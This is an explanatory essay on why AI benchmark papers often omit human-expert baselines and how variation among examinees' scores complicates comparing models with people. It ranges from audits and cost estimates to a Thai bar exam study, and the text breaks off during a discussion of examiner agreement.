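# Why AI benchmark papers often omit human-expert baselines, and how variation among examinees complicates the comparison

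## What a human-expert baseline is and how often papers report one

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with an answer key or marking scheme, that researchers use to score AI models. Some benchmarks reuse questions from human exams, such as medical licensing papers, and others use new questions that specialists write in the same format. Each model usually gets a single percentage score. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same questions, and an expert baseline is the score of people with recognised training in the field. Without a baseline, readers can rank the models against each other but cannot tell how they compare with people.

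*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known benchmark of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The eight models in the paper scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. A later model, Claude Fable 5, reached 53%, a record at the time according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In November 2026 its developer, Anthropic, reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rising scores show that models have improved, but not whether 74.2% would be a good mark for a person.

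A human score on this exam could be almost anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on who takes it. Each contributor presumably knows the answer to their own question, so a team of all the contributors would score close to 100%. A single person taking the whole exam would do far worse. One sample question in the paper asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports; few people could answer both. The rough floor of 5% comes from guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed blindly at those and left the rest blank would expect at most 24% × 1/5, or about 5%.

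Phan and colleagues describe a gap between the models and "the expert human frontier", but their table of results covers only models. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The paper acknowledges that early scores were low partly because the organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Half of the eight models then scored below 5%. The organisers did not filter the questions against people in the same way, so a low model score on this exam is not evidence that humans would score high.

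### Terms for people and scores

An item is one question in a test. An examinee is a person who sat the real exam, such as a graduate seeking a licence to practise as an audiologist. A participant is a person whom researchers recruit to answer benchmark items, such as a working audiologist paid by the hour to answer the same questions on a screen. An examinee may score differently from a participant who knows just as much, since the examinee has probably revised for months and has a career at stake. Either can supply a human baseline if they answered the same items as the models. On an audiology exam, twenty practising audiologists would supply an expert baseline, while twenty passers-by would supply a human baseline but not an expert one.

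A small invented exam can illustrate the remaining terms, which describe scores. Suppose ten examinees score 47, 55, 58, 61, 64, 66, 68, 71, 77 and 83%, and a model scores 72%. The examinees' average is 65%.

A model's percentile is the percentage of people in its comparison group who scored below it. Eight of the ten examinees scored below the model's 72%, so it is at the 80th percentile of this group. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically are from their average, which is 65% here. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. For this group it is about 10 points, so the model scored 0.7 standard deviations above the average examinee.

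A pass mark is the fixed score that an exam requires, regardless of how other examinees do. If the invented exam has a pass mark of 60%, the model passes, and so do seven of the ten examinees. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of AI in the training of ear, nose and throat specialists, includes a study in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek both exceeded the 60% pass mark of an audiologist qualification exam. A pass mark is not a human baseline, because examiners set it and it doesn't show whether nearly all candidates clear it or only a few.

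### Solvable, better than a typical person, better than an expert

Researchers collect human scores for different purposes, and a baseline that serves one purpose can mislead badly when a reader uses it for another.

The most modest purpose of a human baseline is to check that people can solve the items. An item may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, and a model's "failure" on such an item is uninformative. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes such a check for tasks meant to be easy for people. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks with pen and paper, and nobody attempted a task they had written or already reviewed. They got 80.3% of the 1,260 answers right. The researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and their quality selection left 136 tasks in the final benchmark. On those tasks, 90.8% of the answers were right.

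The rise from 80.3% to 90.8% came from removing tasks, since the answers did not change. Keeping only tasks that at least three of four people solved guarantees a human score of at least 75%. The 90.8% is therefore good evidence that the tasks are fair, which the median solving time of one minute also supports, but it is poor evidence of how well another group of people would do or how far a model falls short of people in general. The selection is nearly the opposite of the one in *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the organisers discarded questions that models could answer. On either set, the builders' selection affects how models compare with people.

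A more ambitious purpose is to find out whether a model does better than a typical person, which requires a sample that resembles the population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI system under the same instructions, with the same response format and tools. The education requirement is there because many real tasks draw on knowledge people acquire through schooling.

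A baseline from the general public is a sensible reference point for tests of memory, attention or everyday reasoning, but on a professional exam it would be very easy to beat. Adults who have never studied audiology would probably score not much above the 25% guessing rate on four-option audiology questions, so a model that scored 40% would comfortably outperform them and still fail the exam.

Most readers of an exam-style benchmark have a comparison with experts in mind, so the participants' training has to match the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires any report that describes its human baseline as "expert" to state the participants' fields of expertise. A virologist is an expert on some biology questions and close to a layperson on others. An "expert score" on a test as broad as *Humanity's Last Exam* has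 no meaning until someone decides whether each expert answers every question or only those in their own field.

The same model score can therefore be above or below human level, depending on which people set the baseline. Suppose adults in general average 30% on a law exam, newly qualified lawyers 65% and specialists 85%. A model that scores 72% does far better than the average adult, somewhat better than the average new lawyer and clearly worse than the average specialist.

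### How many papers include people at all

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for large language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and language-model screening to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially modified an existing one.

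Of these articles, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and the rest gave no human score of any kind. The published tally lists 146 "yes" answers and 305 "no" answers, a total of 451 for 445 articles, but this mismatch changes the share by less than half a percentage point.

The figure's reliability depends on how consistently the reviewers judged. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected if people picked answers at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The mean across 30 questions was 0.524, which is only moderate. Agreement was somewhat higher on the question about human baselines, where the reviewers gave the same answer for 80.5% of the papers. Since random picking between "yes" and "no" would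 produce 50% agreement, kappa for that question is (0.805 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.61.

For about one paper in five, reviewers still disagreed about whether it has a human baseline. The following rough estimates assume that reviewers err independently of each other. If their only errors were overlooking baselines, perhaps in appendices, they missed about 30% of them and the true share is near 46%. If their only errors were crediting baselines that weren't there, the true share is near 21%. The 32.4% figure is therefore imprecise, but even at the high estimate most of the papers have no human baseline.

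Even fewer of the articles, 16.0%, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These are especially important for human baselines, because an average over a handful of people can be off by many points. A more recent audit, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), covers papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model grades the competing systems. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty. The higher rate may reflect better habits, or only differences in the kind of paper and the coding method, since an AI model coded the papers in this audit.

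Papers are often vague about the model's side of the comparison as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law, and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text stated when the evaluation took place. Even when the human score was measured carefully, readers may not be able to tell when the model was tested.

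*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what papers report about the people they tested, as part of a study of how viewing conditions change human scores. Its audit covers the 101 benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, that were in the widely available testing toolkit VLMEvalKit as of January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages in each source paper, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source.

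No human baseline was found for 52 of the 101 benchmarks. Of the 49 that had one, 47 gave a numerical score. But 28 benchmarks, or 27.7% of the total, reported a human score without saying how many people produced it. That leaves at most 21 with both a human baseline and a participant count. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants.

A human score is hard to use without a participant count. A reported human accuracy of 90% could come from two of a paper's authors or from two hundred strangers, and it would be far more uncertain with only two people. Of the 47 published scores, 40 are above 70%. Kang and colleagues note that, for three benchmarks whose items they retested, the original scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks, which is the most modest of the purposes above. They also point out that missing details are a gap in documentation and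 do not prove that the original studies were careless.

Nearly half of the visual benchmarks have a human baseline, compared with a third of the language-model benchmarks. This difference is not evidence of progress over time, because the two surveys covered different subjects and selected benchmarks differently. Kang and colleagues counted benchmarks that a toolkit's maintainers had chosen to include, while Bean and colleagues counted all benchmarks from six conferences that passed their filters.

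Neither count separates out exam-style benchmarks, which is a serious limitation here. Bean and colleagues report that 38.2% of their benchmarks drew on "human exams and other pre-existing sources", which they describe elsewhere in the paper as reusing previous benchmarks or human exams. The share based on exams alone must be smaller, but they do not give it. The published totals also don't show how much this group overlaps with the 32.4% that have a human baseline, so the share of the group with a baseline could be anything from zero to about 85% (32.4 divided by 38.2). Exam-style benchmarks probably also lack baselines in most cases, but these totals are not enough to confirm it.

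Every expert baseline is also a human baseline, so by these counts at most 32.4% of the language-model benchmarks and 48.5% of the visual ones can have an expert baseline. The real shares are probably much lower. Bean and colleagues' reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the paper presents "a human baseline on the task", so four people with pen and paper would have counted the same as a panel of practising surgeons.

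## Why benchmark authors leave human experts out

Some researchers who publish a benchmark without a human baseline explain why, and others do not. Most of the explanations are good reasons not to have the same few experts answer every question, but they are weaker reasons to report no human score at all, because researchers can often test a narrower group of people on part of the benchmark.

### Too many fields for one expert

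Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) built *QuantumBench* from exercises and exams in university courses on quantum science, which they turned into 769 multiple-choice questions with eight options each. They tested models from six companies but did not measure human accuracy because "enlisting domain experts across all subfields in the dataset was infeasible". They call a human baseline desirable and leave it to future work.

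The questions cover nine fields, including optics, nuclear physics, quantum computation and string theory, and few physicists are experts in all of them. Even the three researchers who rated the questions for the project could skip any outside their expertise.

In place of a human score, the researchers rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and the training it requires from 1 (high school) to 4 (a PhD). The averages were 2.68 and 2.37, and no question ended up with the top rating on either scale, so the benchmark is roughly an undergraduate physics test. But the ratings only reflect how hard a question looks. The researchers rated one question about angular momentum as easy, yet the models got it right only about 29% of the time. Without answers from physicists, readers can't tell whether the models failed at something easy or the question is harder than it looks.

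The ratings also weaken the case for omitting a human baseline, because if no question requires a PhD in its subfield, the participants don't need one either. Quantum mechanics and optics account for 369 of the 769 questions, so graduate students who had taken courses in both could supply a baseline for nearly half the benchmark. Minami and colleagues advise against comparing a model's scores across fields, because the fields differ in difficulty. A separate human score for each field would fit that advice.

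Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) faced the problem of specialisation within a single discipline in *SFBench*. The benchmark contains 197 claims in materials science, for example that researchers have made a superconductor from a particular mix of metals. An AI system rates each claim's feasibility from −2 to 2. Ten experts wrote the claims, with at least two in each of four areas: lithium-ion batteries, aerospace alloys, one family of superconductors and thin-film semiconductors.

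Costello and colleagues found that experts had trouble judging claims even within their own areas, because each tended to write about a narrow topic that the other expert didn't know well enough. They had already expected that a specialist in superconductors would struggle with claims about alloys. The organisers had to ask for claims that a colleague in the same area could reasonably assess. They concluded that people are often very accurate on narrow topics and only moderately accurate outside them. They base this on their experience running the project, and give no accuracy figures for experts inside and outside their specialities.

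They do report how well the experts agreed. A second expert rated each claim, and agreement with the claim's author was 0.56 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When one thought a claim feasible and the other infeasible, the claim's author used the second expert's comments to revise the claim, and sometimes the score. The second expert then rated the claim again, and agreement rose to 0.74.

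Costello and colleagues report that the models they tested, the newest of which was GPT-5, fell short of expert agreement. But 0.74 is a generous human standard, because the authors had rewritten the disputed claims and the second expert had already seen them once. A materials scientist reading the finished claims for the first time would probably do somewhat worse.

One way to deal with specialisation is to match experts to questions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, has a human baseline covering biology, chemistry and physics. Its researchers recruited experts who had not built the benchmark and gave each person tasks in their own subdomains. About 74% of the group had doctorates, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of 39. Participants answered each question, explained their reasoning and stated their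 confidence, then repeated the same questions with background information.

This kind of baseline combines the scores of many specialists, each answering questions in their own field, so it is a higher standard than any one person could meet across all three sciences. Readers need to know this when they compare it with the score of a model that answered every question. Still, the researchers were able to measure a human score despite the range of subjects.

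### What an expert baseline would cost

Authors cite cost as a reason for leaving out human experts less often than one might expect, given how expensive experts' time is. Minami and colleagues mention that experts are difficult to enlist but say nothing about paying them. Costello and colleagues do write "People are expensive", but they are discussing who should write test questions.

Benchmark authors can roughly estimate whether the cost of a baseline is a serious obstacle by multiplying the number of items by the number of people who answer each one, the hours each answer takes, and the hourly pay.

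*Humanity's First Exam* provides real figures for estimating the cost of a human baseline on an easy test. Four people answered each of its 315 candidate tasks, and the median time per task was 1.5 minutes, so the 1,260 answers would take about 31.5 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, the baseline would cost $630. The true cost would probably be somewhat higher, because a few slow answers raise the average time above the median.

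Expert questions take longer to answer. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law-school exam questions, reports that three legal experts each spent about 10 hours marking 50 answers, or 12 minutes per answer. Twelve minutes is also a plausible time for answering an undergraduate physics problem, although marking and answering are different tasks. The table assumes 12 minutes for each quantum question and 30 minutes for each question in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The rates of pay are also assumptions.

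| Baseline | Items | Answers per item | Minutes per answer | Hours | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam*, all candidate tasks | 315 | 4 | 1.5 | 31.5 | $20 | $630 |
| Minami and colleagues, all questions | 769 | 3 | 12 | 461 | $100 | $46,140 |
| Minami and colleagues, random sample | 100 | 3 | 12 | 60 | $100 | $6,000 |
| Phan and colleagues, all questions | 2,500 | 3 | 30 | 3,750 | $100 | $375,000 |
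| Phan and colleagues, random sample | 200 | 3 | 30 | 300 | $100 | $30,000 |

Models are far cheaper to test than human experts. Fan and colleagues spent about $320 on commercial services to generate models' answers to their law questions and another $100 to grade them with GPT-4o. A team with that budget could not pay $46,140 for a human baseline.

Cost can justify testing people on fewer questions, but it is only sometimes a good reason to omit the human baseline entirely. Using a random sample of the questions reduces the cost in proportion. Testing people on 100 of the 769 quantum questions would cost about $6,000 and make the human score less certain by a few percentage points. Even that may be too much for a small academic group, but large projects have less of an excuse. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each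 of the next 500. On these assumptions, a baseline on 200 questions would have cost 6% of the prize money.

### Law answers that are hard to mark alike

Fan and colleagues built 7,537 questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law school. Students had taken the original exams between 2016 and 2023, but institutional restrictions prevented the researchers from accessing their results. Those results would have been of little use for the multiple-choice questions anyway, because the researchers had created these by recombining statements from the original exams, and no student had answered them in that form.

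The team therefore ran its own human test on some of the open questions, which ask for a written legal argument. It then decided that a direct comparison with models was "not appropriate" and published no human scores for these questions.

One problem was that people and models write different kinds of answers. Law students work under strict time limits and learn to be concise, while the models had no time limit. The marking instructions award credit roughly in proportion to how many points of the reference solution an answer covers, so a student who skips a seemingly obvious step could easily lose marks.

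The grading system caused another problem. Three language models grade each open answer, and the lowest grade counts. Fan and colleagues had checked this system against three legal experts on 50 answers, all written by models. For each expert, they compared the expert's grade and the automatic grade with the average of the other two experts' grades. The automatic grade was closer to that average in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on the expert. But when the system graded answers written by people, the experts found that its grades matched their own judgement less well. The researchers could have written new instructions for human answers, but then people and models would have been graded by different standards.

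These are good reasons to withhold human scores that came from the automatic grader. But legal experts could still provide a human baseline by marking student and model answers themselves, without knowing who wrote which. At 12 minutes per answer, three experts could each mark 50 student answers and 50 model answers in 60 hours total. Their marks would be noisy, since pairs of experts in the study differed by an average of 1.95 points on a ten-point scale, but much of that noise would cancel out over 50 answers.

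Hiding who wrote each answer would be more difficult. The experts noticed that some models cited laws and court decisions that did not exist, which might reveal that a model wrote the answer. The difference in working time would also remain unless the researchers gave participants more time or limited the length of the models' answers.

Fan and colleagues also think that answering a representative sample of their questions would place an unrealistic burden on any one student. The questions come from 116 courses, and no law student takes all of those courses.

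Fan and colleagues avoided both problems by testing two people on 30 four-option questions in Swiss law. A Bachelor-level student answered 18 correctly (60%), and a lawyer with doctoral-level training answered 24 (80%). The researchers describe the result as preliminary and suggest that people with advanced legal expertise appear to outperform the reasoning models of the time on these questions.

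The evidence for that is weak. The two participants' scores were only six questions apart, and testing one person at each level can't show how much scores vary among students or among lawyers. The choice of questions adds uncertainty. For a score of 80% on 30 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. The same lawyer could plausibly have scored 70% or 90% on another 30 questions of similar difficulty.

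The test is more useful as a demonstration of method. The researchers limited it to one country's law and one answer format, so they did not need a lawyer who knew every subject or a grader that could read both styles of writing. With twenty lawyers instead of one, they would have had a respectable expert baseline for part of the benchmark.

### Questions that few people could answer

A human baseline might seem pointless on an extremely difficult benchmark, since most participants would get most questions wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is the obvious example. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the final account of the benchmark, appeared in *Nature* that January. It contains no overall human score and gives no reason for leaving one out. Like the organisers' 2025 paper, it reports results only for models. GPT-5 scored highest, at 25.3%.

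The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers, who helped contributors improve them and judged whether they met the guidelines. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

Two audits came closer to a human test. Before the release, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions, and later a second sample of 200. When the students flagged an error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's author until everyone agreed. The organisers used this process to estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions.

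The audits measured how often people disputed the answer key, so subtracting 15.4% from 100% does not give human accuracy. A student who got a question wrong, then read and accepted the official solution, would lose a mark in a human baseline but presumably would not count as disagreeing. The students' accuracy could therefore have been far below 85%. The article doesn't report their accuracy, although they had already done much of the work that a baseline requires.

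When a benchmark has no measured human score, papers can use other figures instead. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on improving models' scientific reasoning, puts the average accuracy of human experts on *Humanity's Last Exam* above 90%. The passage describes no experiment and gives no number of participants, and the *Nature* article contains no such result. The figure would be plausible if each contributor answered only their own question, but it is much less plausible for experts seeing the questions for the first time, because they would often disagree with the answer key even when they knew the subject.

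The lack of a baseline matters more now that models have improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which corresponds to about 1,855 of the 2,500 questions. No individual could plausibly match that, so the model almost certainly has a wider range of this kind of knowledge than any one person.

The score doesn't show whether the model is better than specialists in their own fields. For example, about 41% of the questions are in mathematics, and mathematicians' average on questions from their own branches could be well below or well above 74%. The organisers have published nothing that shows which is true.

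Errors in the answer key make the score even harder to interpret. If all the disputed answers (15.4%) were wrong, someone who knew the correct answer to every question would score about 85%, and 74.2% would be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The real maximum could be higher, because some disputed answers are right. In several cases, one reviewer found an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted.

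The amount of disagreement also depends on the subject and the method of counting. It was about 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that people who treat accuracy on the exam as a single number assume that such errors are few and evenly spread.

The organisers write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently. That limit is sensible. The claim of expert-level performance relies on experts having written the questions, since nobody has measured how experts score on them.

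Difficulty is a poor reason to leave people out. The organisers would need to choose participants carefully and expect low scores, but a low human score would still be informative. If specialists averaged 40% on unfamiliar questions in their own fields, readers would see the models' results very differently. The organisers could have sought a baseline in mathematics alone, where about 1,025 questions were available, and asked each participant to answer a sample from the branches they knew.

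### Examinees who differ too much from one another

Benchmarks that reuse real exams seem to have an advantage because many people have already answered the questions. Their scores vary, sometimes enormously. Researchers might reasonably hesitate to reduce them to one "human" number, but it is hard to find a paper that gives this reason for reporting no human score. Exam-based papers more often describe other problems or report a human figure despite the variation.

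Researchers sometimes can't get the data they need for a human baseline. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Assessment* tests models on the TUS, a Turkish medical exam. The body that runs the exam doesn't release individual scores, so the researchers used the highest score in each of the two sections. These were 115 correct answers in basic medical sciences and 111 in clinical sciences, for a total of 226 out of 240, or 94.2%.

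Different candidates may have achieved the two top scores. Suppose one candidate scored 115 and 95, and another scored 100 and 111. Their totals would be 210 and 211, but adding the top score from each section would give 226. The combined figure is therefore an upper limit on the best candidate's total and can't be used to estimate a typical candidate's. The researchers recognise this and offer the figure only as an illustration.

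*Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which had better data, compares 20 models with students who sat the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, in 2024. More than four million people took the exam, so the group must have included very strong and very weak students, but the paper still reports a student baseline for each subject area. All 20 models beat the baseline in humanities, natural sciences and languages, and the weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it only in mathematics.

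Researchers can also choose examinees who resemble each other. *Large language models as data-driven engines for benchmarking preventive and clinical knowledge* uses the results of 93 final-year dental students in China, the full enrolment of one programme in each of three years, who had the same teachers and syllabus. The researchers present this uniformity as a strength because it gives them a clearly defined group to compare the models with. They also warn that the students, unlike the models, worked under exam pressure and a two-hour limit, so the scores are a point of reference and not a test of equivalence.

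Of the three studies, this dental study comes closest to treating variation as a problem, and it responded by narrowing the comparison group. That is reasonable if readers know whom the baseline describes. Students from one school may score quite differently from dentists in general, and their scores may also vary less. Researchers who have the full range of scores can publish it along with the average, which is more informative than leaving people out.

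### Reasons that outsiders can only infer

Many benchmarks are used mainly to rank models, which requires no human score. Phan and colleagues' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* has no entry for people. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically significant margin. A developer can use this table to see whether a new model has overtaken a rival without knowing how a professor would score.

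A focus on ranking models is a sound reason to omit a human baseline as long as a paper makes no claims about human performance. It is not a sound reason for this exam's paper, which describes a gap between models and human experts. The paper also doesn't say that the focus on ranking led to the omission, so that explanation is uncertain.

Ethics review could also discourage researchers from testing people. Many institutions require approval before their staff collect data from people, but usually not before they test a model. Fan and colleagues note that their dataset required no ethics review under Swiss rules because it contained no personal or human-subject data. They don't give this as a reason for having so little human data, and they did test a few people. For a simple test of legal or physics knowledge, review would more likely lead to delay and paperwork than to a refusal.

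Some researchers may worry that participants will leak the questions. A leak can ruin a benchmark, because a model that has seen the answers in its training data may repeat them without being able to work them out. This is a serious concern for secret questions, such as the private set that *Humanity's Last Exam* holds back to detect memorisation. But it can't justify the lack of a baseline on the exam's 2,500 public questions, which anyone can download, or on the quantum and law benchmarks, whose questions are also online.

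## How widely examinees' scores vary and what that does to a comparison

Exam scores differ a lot even among people with similar training. Medical students in the United States and Canada take Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge part of the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), near the end of their degrees. Scores run from 1 to 300, and USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) gives a mean of 250, a standard deviation of 15 and a pass mark of 218. Among the 69,661 first-time examinees covered by USMLE's *Score Interpretation Guidelines* (2024), a score of 235 was at the 18th percentile and a score of 265 at the 87th, so about two-thirds of them scored within that 30-point range. A model that scored 240 would pass comfortably but outscore only 26% of them.

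### Where the differences come from

On a long exam, most of the spread in scores comes from what people know and how well they have prepared. USMLE puts the standard error of measurement for Step 2 CK at about 5 points. This is the typical shift in a person's score due to luck and the particular questions they got. The standard deviation of scores is 15. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the figures to compare are the variances (the squares of 5 and 15), which are 25 and 225. Luck and the choice of questions therefore account for about 11% of the variance, and lasting differences between examinees account for the rest. Without this measurement error, the standard deviation would fall only from 15 to about 14.

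Luck matters much more to someone close to the pass mark. The sample score report describes an imaginary examinee who scored 219 and passed by one point. On a new set of questions, that person's score would fall between 211 and 227 about two-thirds of the time, so they could easily fail.

Both students and experienced professionals also do well on some tasks and badly on others. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, studied 18 practising anaesthesiologists who each managed two simulated emergencies, such as a hidden haemorrhage during surgery. Two trained raters marked each performance. The correlation between a doctor's scores on the two emergencies was only about 0.2, so one score predicted roughly 4% of the variance in the other. Eighteen people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the finding is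 consistent with many earlier results. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call this dependence on the task the most important empirical result for tests of practical performance, because it means that a reliable score requires many tasks.

The score for a written answer also depends on who marks it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) traces the evidence back to 1912, when Starch and Elliott began to show that teachers gave identical exam papers marks that differed by dozens of points. It also cites a British clinical exam in which examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

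*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which five people independently marked 60 scripts of five physics essays each. Two markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, and the correlation between their rankings of the scripts was 0.05. Which student ranked higher therefore depended almost entirely on the marker. A multiple-choice benchmark avoids this problem.

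### Splitting the variation into parts

Researchers in educational measurement can estimate how much each source contributes. The method is called generalisability theory, and its simplest version describes one person's score on one item as a sum:

X = μ + p + i + pi + e

Here μ is the average over all people and items, p is how much better or worse than average the person is in general, and i is how much easier or harder than average the item is. The person-by-item term, pi, is how much better or worse the person does on this item than expected from p and i. The residual, e, covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a misread question.

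Suppose candidates on a law exam average 5 out of 10 per question. One candidate generally scores a point above average (p = 1), and a question on company law is 1.5 points harder than average (i = −1.5). The candidate used to work for a company registrar, which earns her 2 extra points on this question (pi = 2), but she runs short of time and loses half a point (e = −0.5). Her score is 5 + 1 − 1.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.

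Across many people and items, the variances of the parts add up to the total variance:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(pi) + σ²(e)

When several people mark the answers, Peh and colleagues add terms for each marker's strictness and for how that strictness varies between candidates and between items. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that the more of the variation in marks comes from a source, the more that source affects the marks.

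Data from a single occasion mix the person-by-item part with the residual, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) points out in a study of survey answers. If a lawyer gets one tax question wrong, that answer alone can't show whether she is weak on tax or made a slip. To tell which, researchers need her to answer again on another day, so a human baseline with one answer per person per item can't separate the person-by-item part from the residual.

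The shares differ greatly between tests. *Development and validation of immediate self-feedback very short answer questions* covers 94 medical students who answered ten pharmacology questions on two occasions. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* covers a test of simulated office work for managers. The table also includes the anaesthesiologists' scores for behaviour, such as teamwork and communication, in the two pairs of emergencies that Sinz and colleagues analysed.

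| Test | Person | Item or task | Person-by-item | Markers or occasions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology questions | 16% | 10% | 11% | 7% | 55% |
| Managers' office tasks | 53% | 4% | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Anaesthesiologists, pair 1 | 24% | 0% | 46% | 13% | 18% |
| Anaesthesiologists, pair 2 | 9% | 45% | 16% | 18% | 13% |

Part of the contrast arises because each "item" in the managers' test is a sum of four smaller ones, so much of the random variation cancels out. The two pairs of emergencies also gave very different results, which is unsurprising with only ten doctors in one group and eight in the other.

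The 16% for the pharmacology students looks small because it refers to single answers. Averaging over ten questions leaves the person's share of the variance unchanged but divides the person-by-item part and the residual by ten. The variance of the students' total scores on one occasion is therefore proportional to 16.5 + 1.5 + (11.0 + 55.4) / 10 = 24.6, where the 1.5 represents students having a good or bad day. The person's general level accounts for 16.5 of the 24.6, or two-thirds, and would account for nearly 90% with 100 similar questions.

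### Forty-two students and eight models on a Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock session of the Thai bar exam held in early 2026. The session was all essays, unlike the American bar exam that GPT-4 passed. Forty-two law students and legal practitioners preparing for the real exam had three hours to handwrite answers to three questions on partnership and company law, without electronic aids.

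Eight AI models answered the same questions. The researchers told them to write in the style of a student's exam answer, then had the answers copied into the standard booklets and shuffled in with the rest. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models. The same people marked everyone's answers by the same rules, which avoided the difficulty that led Fan and colleagues to withhold human scores on open questions in Swiss law.

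Each question was worth 10 points, and the conventional pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30. Each question had its own examiner, who marked all 50 candidates' answers to it.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
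| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Average of the students | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The students' median score was 11.5, their best was 21 and their standard deviation was 4.65. The models' average of 13.12 was about a point above the average student, nearly two points short of a pass and eight points behind the best student. A paper could accurately describe this result as "better than humans", "not good enough to practise" or "far behind the best humans".

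The gap between the averages is small compared with the spread of the students' scores, at 0.23 standard deviations (1.08 / 4.65). Half the students scored 11.5 or less, and 27 of the 42 scored below 15, so a candidate who scored 13.12 would be between the 50th and 64th percentiles.

The models' scores varied widely around their average of 13.12. Two models scored 20, one point below the best student, while Grok 4.1 Fast beat only four students. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.28 for the models, although the eight totals give about 4.9. By either figure, the models' scores varied about as much as the students' did.

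The study's text also counts only two of the eight models as passing (25%), compared with 15 of the 42 students (36%). But GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 16 is above the pass mark too, which brings the models' pass rate to 37.5%, practically the same as the students'. With only eight models, miscounting one is enough to make them look clearly worse than the students.

The choice of questions could also have reversed the order of the averages. The models did worse than the students on question 1, about a partner's liability for the firm's debts, and better on the other two. If question 3 had been another question just like question 1, the models would have averaged 11.25 (3.00 + 5.25 + 3.00) and the students 12.17 (3.86 + 4.45 + 3.86). This is an example of the person-by-item part of the variation, with the models counted as "persons".

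### One missing citation and three examiners

To test the marking, the researchers had all three examiners mark the same 15 answers, which came from five candidates. Agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as for kappa. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.09 to 0.71, because there were so few answers.

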